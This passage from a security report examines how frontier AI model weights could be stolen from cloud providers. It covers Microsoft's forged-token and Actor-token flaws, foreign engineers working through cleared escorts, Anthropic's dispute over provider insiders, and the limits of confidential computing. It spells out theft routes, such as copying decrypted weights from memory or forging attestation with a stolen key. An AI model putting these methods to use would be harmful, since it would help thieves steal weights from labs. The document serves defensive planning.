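The first condition is harder to judge from outside. A region with its own login system and keys should reject a token signed with a commercial key. But Microsoft's consumer and enterprise systems also had separate keys, and its mail service accepted the wrong one because of a shared list and an incomplete check. If a provider copied such a list into a classified region with the rest of its software, the separation could fail in the same way.

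| What went wrong in 2023 | Would isolation from the internet have helped? |
|---|---|
| Hackers sent forged tokens from abroad | Yes, because they would have had no route to the service |
| A key stayed in use for years too long | No, although a thief would have had more trouble using it |
| The mail service did not check which system a key belonged to | No, because classified regions can run the same code |
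| A key left the secure signing system | Partly, if staff had to pass every outgoing file through an inspected transfer |
| Most customers lacked the logs they needed | No |
| Microsoft left a wrong explanation uncorrected for six months | No |

A classified region might be worse than an internet-connected one for the last two problems. Fewer outside researchers can examine the service, so the provider is more likely to be the only one that knows about a flaw. Cloud companies also don't always publish flaws that they can fix without customers doing anything. And if the details of an incident were classified, the provider could explain them only to the lab's cleared employees.

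If the region's login system also controls the keys that decrypt the weights, a forged token could give an attacker access to both the encrypted weights and the keys. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the keys in a separate system under its own control, so that an attacker would have to break into both systems. This protects stored weights but not weights in use.

A lab with its own facility would also need a login system and could make the same mistakes. It might postpone rotating a key, as Microsoft did, because the last attempt had caused an outage. But its engineers could replace a key on the day they suspected a theft, without waiting for a provider to investigate.

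### Microsoft's repairs

Within weeks, Microsoft cleared stored credentials that depended on the stolen key, updated the faulty libraries and replaced its other signing keys. The hackers went back to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the fixes had worked. Longer-term changes became part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program announced in November 2023.

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that create signatures internally so that the key never has to leave. Microsoft now rotates the keys automatically. In a blog post quoted by TechTarget, Microsoft executive Charlie Bell wrote that the change covered both the public cloud and the company's "United States government clouds." He did not specify in that statement whether these included the air-gapped ones.

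Microsoft then added confidential computing, which also interests labs as a way to protect model weights. In its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, the company announced that the consumer signing service now ran on virtual machines with this protection and that it was moving Entra ID's signing service to them too. A signing service is much easier to protect this way than a frontier model, because a key is tiny and the calculations are short. Almost two years after the intrusion, Microsoft was making these repairs without knowing for certain how the hackers had got in. Bell wrote only of the methods "we suspect" they had used, as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach*.

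By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing. Its standard libraries checked more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used inside the company, up from 73% in the first progress report. The rest still went through other code, and in 2023 the attackers had needed only one service with an incomplete check. Without giving percentages for either, Microsoft also reported that stateful validation, the method Google had described to the Board, had "high coverage" of critical tokens, and that it had narrowed what many of its keys can sign.

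Microsoft has also improved its logging and disclosure. It now gathers security logs from its production systems in one place and keeps them for two years, although only about 72% of its services fully met its standard for log formats in November 2025. By then, it had disclosed 53 cloud flaws that year for which customers didn't need to take any action. Providers had often not disclosed such flaws.

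The latest update, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a blog post on the same report, the company has isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one of its environments into another, and has more than 350 automatic detections for suspicious behavior. Phishing-resistant login now covers 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices, but it would not have stopped Storm-0558, which bypassed the login step entirely.

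All of these numbers come from Microsoft, and a customer has no easy way to verify them. Shortly after the report came out, Rob Joyce, who served on the Board while he was the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, credited the company with a significant effort to replace outdated technology (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). That work was well advanced by the time a separate flaw in Entra ID came to light in 2025.

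## Two later Microsoft failures: foreign support staff and an identity flaw

Unlike Storm-0558, which relied on a stolen key, two Microsoft problems that became public in 2025 involved no theft. Microsoft had let engineers in China help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon, and a Dutch researcher found that a token from one Microsoft customer could give him control of another customer's accounts. A classified region should prevent the first problem by admitting only cleared staff, and limit the second by running its own identity system.

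### How engineers in China worked on Pentagon systems

In its January 2025 guide for cloud providers, DISA, a Pentagon agency, limited access at Impact Levels 4 and 5 to US citizens, US nationals and "US persons," a legal category that includes permanent residents. At IL6, the Secret level, only citizens qualified. These limits were awkward for Microsoft, which has large operations in China, India and the European Union.

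In July 2025, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, revealed how Microsoft had worked around the rule for nearly a decade. The company used "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances who entered commands on behalf of foreign engineers. A typical job went as follows:

1. A Microsoft engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a support task, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find a fault.
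2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket.
3. The two met on Teams, Microsoft's video-call service.
4. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud.

One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff every month.

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who promoted the idea, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft rejected this because the extra labor would have made the service too expensive, and instead used escorts, which Crowley called "the path of least resistance."

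The practice had a precedent in physical maintenance. Under guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, uncleared repair workers may enter a restricted office if a cleared and technically qualified employee supervises them. Supervisors can fairly easily notice a visitor opening the wrong cabinet, but they have much more trouble working out what a long command will do.

### What an escort could catch

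Many escorts were poorly prepared to judge the commands. An Insight Global job advertisement from January 2025 offered pay starting at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. One escort told ProPublica that people got the job because they were cleared, not because they were software engineers. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, acknowledged that an escort would not know if a script named something like "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

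For a lab, the dangerous command might be a routine request to save a faulty machine's memory to a file. Like a crash dump, that file could contain decrypted weights. To recognize the danger, the escort would have to know how the model uses memory. The engineer would still have to get the file out, perhaps by requesting a second task that also looked routine.

Microsoft defended the arrangement, telling ProPublica that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that a US employee reviewed requests in a process called "Lockbox." It also used automated checks for flaws in new code. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, considered the remaining risk minimal because audit logs could also reveal problems. Erickson argued that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems,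 and that an escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

Some of these safeguards could have been effective, but Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't judge it. The claim about direct access is weaker, because an engineer who dictates every command can attack the system without his own account if the person typing can't recognize a malicious command.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the escort system for spying. Critics worried that someone could, because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data and an engineer in China would find it hard to refuse them. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said he and his former colleagues would have loved to have such access.

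### Whether the escorts reached classified regions

There is no public record of foreign engineers working in a classified region. ProPublica found the escorts at Impact Levels 4 and 5, and DISA told reporters that it allowed them in "select unclassified environments." A ProPublica follow-up reported that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in GCC, its basic government edition, whose users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

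The same arrangement would have been hard to run at IL6. Under DISA's January 2025 guide, everyone with access to an IL6 system needs at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance, and a deeper one if the job could affect systems across the government. Administrators log in with a hardware token for SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. They must also meet the Pentagon's standards for experience, training and certification. The guide exempts commercial providers from those standards at lower levels.

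Cleared engineers may still depend on advice they cannot fully check. Erickson said that when an underlying cloud service fails, only the people at Microsoft who work on that service know how to fix it. Most of those people are presumably outside the classified regions. A cleared engineer who follows their instructions is in a similar position to an escort, though probably better trained. An outside adviser can't see the engineer's screen, which makes it harder to direct an attack step by step, but a script prepared in advance may work without that guidance.

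DISA's personnel rule applies to people with access to the system, but a programmer can affect a system without access to it. Crowley used this argument to defend Microsoft's global workforce. He said he had once asked a federal official where the code in other suppliers' products came from, and the official couldn't be certain that only US citizens had worked on it. Crowley had an obvious interest in making this point, but it is fair, and it also applies to classified regions, since they run the commercial company's code.

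### How the rules changed

Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud. The following week, it promised similar steps for GCC but declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

The Pentagon was also inconsistent. ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access its systems. But his office later told ProPublica (2025) that escorted foreigners, who could view systems but not operate them, might still be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country of origin.

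The written rules changed three times in the next year. ProPublica described the first revision, and its *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* covers the law that followed. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by InfusionPoints, a company that sells help with these requirements, describes the latest version.

| Date | Who may work on the Pentagon's cloud |
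|---|---|
| January 2025 | US citizens, nationals and other US persons at Impact Levels 4 and 5; only citizens at IL6 |
| September 2025 | Foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" may work under technically qualified escorts; providers must log both people's identities and countries, the commands and any changed settings |
| December 2025 | A new law bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access |
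| June 2026 | Escorts are only for visitors without electronic access, such as cleaners; everyone with system access at Impact Levels 4 to 6 needs the investigation for a Secret clearance |

The September revision banned the practice that had caused the scandal, but it was more permissive than the January text in openly allowing some foreign staff. The word "indirect" in the December law matters more here, since it plausibly covers an engineer who sends commands through somebody else. The June 2026 rules go further and, as InfusionPoints interprets them, require anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support to be personally eligible.

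According to ProPublica, Hegseth also ordered a third-party audit of the escort program and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about." The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of both in December 2025. The new law requires the defense secretary to brief Congress by June 2026, and every year after that, on security incidents and how well the controls work.

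### A token that worked for other customers

The second problem was a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for companies and agencies. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found it in July 2025 while preparing conference talks. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) explains that it could have let him take over nearly any Entra ID tenant in the world. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), lists the flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

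The flaw involved Actor tokens, an undocumented type of token that Microsoft's services use among themselves. When the email service makes a request to another service on a user's behalf, it obtains an Actor token, which the login system signs, and puts it inside a second document that names the user. The second document is unsigned, so anyone who holds the Actor token can name any user.

Actor tokens were risky even within a single tenant. Each token lasts 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it during that time. It also bypasses the rules customers set for logins, such as requiring an approved device.

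Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing a customer's directory of users, checked that the Actor token was genuine but didn't check that it came from the same tenant as the user in the unsigned document. Mollema obtained a token in his own test tenant and wrote in the details of another test tenant. He expected the interface to reject the token, but it was accepted.

An attacker would also have needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and a user's internal number. Microsoft assigned the internal numbers in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed a valid one in minutes to hours. The attacker could then have looked up the tenant's administrators and impersonated one.

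Anyone with an administrator's identity can access email and files, and can also grant themselves rights over everything the customer runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A lab that kept its weights there would have been at risk even if no employee had lost a password. No security setting would have helped, because only Microsoft could add the missing check.

### The repair and the missing logs

Microsoft acted much faster than it had on the aging key in the Storm-0558 case. Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by July 17. On August 6, it added restrictions on who could request Actor tokens for the old interface. It published the official notice on September 4, and Mollema followed with his own account on September 17.

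Microsoft found no evidence of misuse, but customers can do little to check this. Neither issuing an Actor token nor reading a directory through the old interface created a log, so an attacker who only copied the directory would have left the customer nothing to find. An attacker who changed something would usually have left an entry in the victim's audit log. Mollema published a search for one sign of such changes, an entry that combines an administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service. Microsoft relied on its own internal records, and it isn't public how much those could have shown.

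Microsoft had already started to remove this kind of access. According to the technology news site The Stack (2025), a Microsoft security executive wrote days before Mollema's report that the company had dealt with more than 1,000 cases of applications with excessive privileges. Mollema complained that Microsoft did not disclose how many services still used Actor tokens.

### Were separate government clouds exposed?

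Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the flaw affected Microsoft's national clouds, the separate versions it runs for the US government and some other customers. Mollema could not test this because he had no account in one. He thought an attacker probably could not have reached a national cloud from the public one, because national clouds sign tokens with their own keys and an Actor token from his tenant would have had the wrong signature. He thought the attack would probably have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud, but he labeled this as speculation.

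Microsoft has not made clear whether its national clouds or air-gapped regions were vulnerable. Tom Gallagher, who runs engineering at its security response center, told The Stack that the company had applied the fix "across our cloud ecosystem." This could include the national clouds and even the air-gapped regions, but he mentioned neither.

Among government customers, those on GCC were presumably exposed because they share the commercial Entra ID, while those on GCC High and DoD were probably safe from an attacker in the public cloud.

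Mollema's reasoning is sound as long as each cloud rejects the others' keys. The Storm-0558 intrusion showed that separate keys don't guarantee this, but it depended on a shared list of keys, and there is no sign that Microsoft made such a list for the national clouds.

The flaw would have been harder to exploit in a classified region. Mollema told The Stack that requesting an Actor token in a trial tenant would be trivial for an attacker who knew the method. Anyone can open a trial tenant in the public cloud, but a classified region admits only agencies and cleared organizations. An intelligence service would first have had to take over an account belonging to one of them, which would have put it inside the boundary that the separate keys protect.

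The same restriction would keep out an uncleared researcher like Mollema, who discovered the flaw by experimenting in tenants he controlled.

Separate identity systems and staffing rules therefore protect against different things. Azure Government's own signing keys would probably have stopped Mollema's token, but they did not stop the engineers in China, because escorts with valid logins entered their commands. A lab needs separation in both identity and staffing, and staffing is harder to verify because it depends on who is advising the person entering the commands.

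### What the accreditation papers revealed

A customer would have had trouble learning about the escort system from Microsoft's accreditation documents. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. It covers "Escorted Access" in several paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. According to the plan, staff who had not passed a background screening could work in Azure Government if a screened operator escorted them. Microsoft did not mention in the plan that some of the escorted staff were foreigners in China, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company.

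Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. DISA did review and accept the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts and blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question." A careful reviewer could have asked who the unscreened staff were and where they worked, but the plan gave no particular reason to suspect that they were foreign.

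Most customers could not have read the plan, because DISA would not release the papers to the public and the Pentagon treats such plans as proprietary. Insight Global's job advertisement revealed more, since the company openly sought someone to bring engineers without clearances "into the secured environment."

The government also missed a direct warning. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress about the escorts. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and referred the matter to the agency's managers, ProPublica reported.

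A provider hires and pays the independent assessors who are meant to catch what it leaves out. Microsoft's assessor, Kratos, told ProPublica that it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately. It did not say whether it knew that unscreened staff included foreigners. A former Microsoft employee claimed that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied.

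FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, began examining Microsoft's GCC High in 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted on its way between servers. According to ProPublica, the reviewers suggested starting with the email service but never got to the others. A former reviewer recalled that two assessment firms had privately told FedRAMP it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos, one of the two, stands by its official assessment.

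In late 2024, an internal report recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and blames the dispute on the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

FedRAMP covers unclassified services, but DISA's staffing rules for IL6 build on FedRAMP's strictest set of controls. A lab renting a classified region would therefore learn from the authorization which background investigations the provider's staff need, but it may have to ask separately who employs them, how skilled they are and whose instructions they follow. The logs that the Pentagon began requiring in September 2025 are a useful model for a contract because they identify both the person who typed a command and the person who supplied it.

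### Amazon, Google and Oracle

Both cases involve Microsoft, but a lab might rent from Amazon instead. When ProPublica asked other providers about their staff, AWS said it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts," and Oracle gave a similar answer. Neither answer rules out support from other foreign countries. Google went further, saying that it had no escort program and that its staff for sensitive systems met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements.

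These are the companies' own descriptions. The evidence on documentation is somewhat better, because FedRAMP's reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided the kind of diagrams that Microsoft had not. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who worked with all three companies, said Amazon and Google had built their clouds from the ground up, while Microsoft built on decades-old software not designed to separate secure systems from insecure ones. Microsoft acknowledges the difficulty but says its products meet federal requirements.

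## Anthropic's dispute over whether its cloud providers count as insiders

Vetting a cloud provider's staff does not protect a lab if the provider itself wants the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude for Anthropic while developing their own competing AI models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to keep its weights safe from these companies and was probably failing to do so. Two Anthropic employees replied.

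"RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May 2025, mainly because of the risk that people with modest resources could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required models at this level to be "highly protected" against theft by most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic did not promise protection against states that targeted it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with access to systems that process model weights.

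### How an executive could steal the weights

Habryka assumed that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. He inferred that a large number of ordinary data centers held copies of the weights. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras there, or access logs that the building's owner could not alter.

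An executive at one of the three companies could therefore order the theft of Claude's weights. Employees might change an access log, or redirect a new Claude server to a machine they had prepared, and then copy the decrypted weights from memory. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could do this without much difficulty. Since Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would keep out, he concluded that the company was probably breaking its promise.

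Habryka inferred much of this from outside the company. For example, he took Anthropic's paper on confidential computing as a sign that its data centers did not yet follow the paper's recommendations. A post that Anthropic published alongside the paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), is better evidence. In it, the company wrote that for now it would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data center and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. This supports Habryka's premise, but it doesn't show how difficult a theft would be.

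Habryka's complaint was that people should be able to rely on a published commitment as written. He did not accuse Anthropic of being especially reckless. He had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the providers could extract the weights even with support from a senior executive. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change had dealt with the concern.

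That change amended a footnote. According to Anthropic's version history, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the change clearly put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also found the scenario unlikely, because he did not believe the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval, or that executives would agree to such a theft until AI was far more capable.

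Clinton's statement and Habryka's claim could both be true. If ASL-3 did not cover theft by a data center's owner, Anthropic could apply the same protections in every data center and still be vulnerable to it. The argument therefore turned to what "insider" meant.

### Who counts as an insider

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including its contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Karnofsky had looked up the term and thought a page by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported a broader meaning. Another participant searched RAND's report on model weights and found that it almost always discussed insider threats in terms of employees, although one passage seemed to include others.

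The two also differed over how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka understood the broad definition to include some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and he expected people inside Anthropic to outnumber the outsiders the definition covered. Neither published a source for his estimate.

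The gap came partly from the policy's wording. A technician who repairs servers in an Amazon data center may have access to a system that processes the weights but not permission to read them. Under the literal definition, he could be a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky had been thinking only of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He admitted he had asked around and still didn't know why Anthropic had worded the definition differently.

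Karnofsky later clarified that he considered the technician in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but added that this was not his decision and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. This left a factual disagreement about whether someone who controls the building but has no permission to read the weights could take them. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult. Habryka thought it would be fairly easy with an executive's help, and offered a bet at two-to-one odds on what an independent expert would say.

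Habryka's reading fits the published policy better, since Anthropic listed "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams. Karnofsky's category still makes sense for designing defenses, because a provider's administrator has the kind of access that makes employees dangerous. But a lab can't directly vet, monitor or dismiss Amazon's employees as it can its own.

### How likely is such a theft?

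Habryka put numbers on his beliefs, all of them personal guesses:

- He thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft.
- He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%.
- He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would accept his interpretation of the policy.

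The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued with Habryka on Twitter that the theft would be a felony and would hurt Microsoft far more than it helped. Habryka agreed that it looked like a poor bet at the time. But he imagined a near future in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stolen weights raised its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%.

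On those figures, the theft would add about 3% to the company's value on average (0.30 × 0.10). At a 10% chance of discovery, it would pay only if the scandal cost less than 30% of the company's value. This leaves out prison sentences, which the executives themselves would serve. The calculation depends almost entirely on the chance of discovery, which is hard to estimate when the thieves keep the access logs.

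A foreign intelligence service would not have these commercial worries. It could recruit or blackmail someone in the provider's management and use the same physical access. For a lab worried about SL5 attackers, this is probably a bigger threat than a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership.

### What Anthropic's policy of 2026 covers

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining that a company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone and citing RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

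Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the main sections don't mention compute providers or repeat the old list of attackers. It is therefore unclear whether the promise about corporate espionage teams still stands.

The main test is now the harm a theft could lead to. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. It suggests precautions against "opportunistic theft." A cloud executive's theft of Claude to improve a competing product would hardly matter under this test. Karnofsky had described the threat similarly during the argument, naming individual terrorists and small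 groups as his main concern.

Anthropic recommends stronger security, roughly SL4, for models that could automate AI research, but companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a lab could follow this recommendation without defending itself against them, though this would be safe only to the extent that the regime could detect a theft.

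Anthropic also relies on contracts. According to its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, vendors that host Anthropic's data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. These terms should expose a careless provider but are less useful against a dishonest one, because an auditor sees the logs and procedures that the provider presents.

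### Would cleared staff prevent it?

One participant in the discussion suggested that companies able to run Top Secret computing for the US government presumably had excellent defenses against insiders. Habryka replied that one could build a data center to withstand its own executives, and that the top-secret cloud might be an example. He said ordinary data centers were not built this way and that, as far as he knew, Claude's weights were in ordinary Amazon data centers.

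Amazon's classified regions restrict individuals more than its commercial regions do, so an uncleared executive could not simply walk in. A provider can also require two people for any sensitive task. Suppose 100 administrators each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of agreeing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one agrees is about 9.5%, but the chance that at least two agree is about 0.5%. Under a two-person rule, those two would also have to be working on the same task.

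This calculation depends on the administrators deciding independently. If their manager orders both to copy a machine's memory and describes it as urgent maintenance, they may never realize they are taking part in a theft. The provider writes the shift rota, decides who may access which machine, and chooses who reviews the logs.

A manager in a classified region would still find it harder to steal data than one in a commercial data center. He would need help from cleared employees, who could lose their careers, and would have to get terabytes of data out of a guarded building. Government officials may also inspect the site, but they might worry less about an unexplained copy of a private tenant's files than about a missing intelligence report.

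Clearances also don't protect against outsiders who advise cleared staff, as Microsoft's use of engineers in China showed. A lab that wants protection from the provider as an organization needs hardware that keeps the weights unreadable even to the people running the data center.

### How confidential computing releases the weights

Confidential computing is meant to provide this. The most relevant description is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper Habryka cited, by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The paper covers inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, but not training.

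The system depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It also depends on attestation, in which the hardware produces signed proof of which program is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that works roughly as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key server holds the key.
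2. The provider's computer starts a small program, called a loader, inside the protected environment. The loader contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its code.
3. The hardware calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the loader and of the software that started the machine. It signs these hashes together with a temporary public key for the loader.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
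5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The provider's computer carries the message but cannot open it, because the matching private key stays inside the protected environment.
6. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If a provider insider adds a line to the loader that copies the weights to a disk, the loader's hash changes and the key server does not release the key. If he copies the stored files instead, he gets only encrypted data. He might keep that data in the hope of obtaining the key years later, so the lab still has a reason to guard it.

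Attestation proves that the approved program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the provider builds the loader, it could hide a function in the finished version that isn't in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build as one remedy, in which the lab and the provider each build the program from the same source code, and any difference between the results reveals tampering.

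### Who should hold the key

The whole arrangement depends on the key server, because whoever controls it decides which programs can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Easiest to set up | The provider could bypass the rules, and an attacker who takes over the lab's cloud account could change them |
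| A machine that the lab controls | The provider cannot edit the rules | The lab must build it securely, connect it safely and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Difficult to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

Using the provider's own service would not protect against Habryka's scenario. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively mean the key must stay inside the protected environment.

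A classified region cannot contact the lab's own key server over the internet. A lab using AWS Secret Cloud for Industry could perhaps put the server in the secure facility at its end of the private line. The lab would then need its own guarded room and cleared staff, but it could turn the server off whenever it had no reason to load a model. Someone would also have to import up-to-date certificates from the hardware manufacturer into the isolated network for the server to use.

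### The problem with accelerators

Accelerators are separate from the main processor, so a system that protects only the processor's memory leaves the weights exposed while the model runs.

Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected environment, so they receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. With other chips, a lab can attach the accelerator to the protected part of the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight," because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave out the connections between accelerators, which is a significant omission because a frontier model usually needs many chips working together.

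Anthropic was exploring the weaker arrangement in June 2025 because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It described a loader that would run in a separate virtual machine and accept only programs reviewed by several engineers and signed by a secure server. The provider's hypervisor would isolate that virtual machine, so the design could stop an attacker who had taken over the rest of Anthropic's inference software, but it still required trust in the provider.

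Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict the outcome. A year later, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open system for confidential inference, still described Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview "without a deployable implementation." It also criticized Google's Private AI Compute because outsiders could not inspect the code and so could hardly verify Google's assurances.

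### Physical attacks and other limits

Chip makers don't promise protection against an attacker who has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against administrators who try to read memory, people who copy unencrypted weights from disks, and standard debugging tools. It excludes physical attacks, a corrupt administrator of the key-release system, and side channels, which are indirect clues about what a chip is processing, such as timing or power use.

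Physical attacks matter most in Habryka's scenario, because the provider can open the machine, attach equipment and take as long as it needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention cold boot attacks, which recover data from memory chips shortly after the power goes off. Encrypting memory makes some physical attacks harder, but an attacker may still find a flaw in the encryption or the chip. Someone could also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data center. RAND therefore wants protected environments at SL4 and SL5 to withstand physical attack, which is more than Nvidia claims to provide.

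An attacker who steals the key that signs attestation documents can forge proof that an approved program is running on protected hardware, much as the Storm-0558 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. The key server would then send him the key to the weights. If the lab finds a flaw in a loader but forgets to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker can also start the old version and exploit the flaw.

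A working service can also fall short of its description. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked a live private AI inference service and confirmed part of its chain of attestations. But the service's gateway built its code at startup instead of running a fixed program whose exact contents the hardware had measured. The attestation also would not have revealed whether someone had added a key for remote administration. The measured claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that served them.

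Bednar still thought the attestation gave users substantially more evidence than they would otherwise have. The audit concerned users' privacy, but a lab trying to protect its weights from theft would have to ask the same questions about exactly what the hardware had measured.

### Combining it with a classified region

Guards and clearances could compensate for some of the hardware's weaknesses. Confidential computing works best against an administrator who attacks through software, while a guarded building makes it hard for one employee to open a server unnoticed. Together, they would force most insiders to recruit accomplices. The provider's management would remain a threat because it controls the building and could arrange a physical attack.

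Commercial clouds already offer much of the technology. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* names Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and the Chinese company Tencent among the providers of confidential virtual machines, which can run ordinary programs with little modification. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed its Nitro system to prevent its operators from accessing customers' data. AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms, and an outside security firm has reviewed it.

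It is unclear from the providers' public descriptions whether any classified region offers confidential computing on AI accelerators. Services usually reach classified regions after a delay, so a lab cannot assume the feature is available there just because the commercial cloud has it. Before moving any weights, the lab would need the provider to confirm in writing which accelerators in the region support the feature, whether the protection covers the links between them, and who controls the key server.

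## The SL5 standard: what an air gap built for a lab would require

A lab that would rather not depend on a cloud provider could build its own isolated facility. The most detailed public plan for one is version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and aims to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, achievable for frontier labs by 2028 or 2029.

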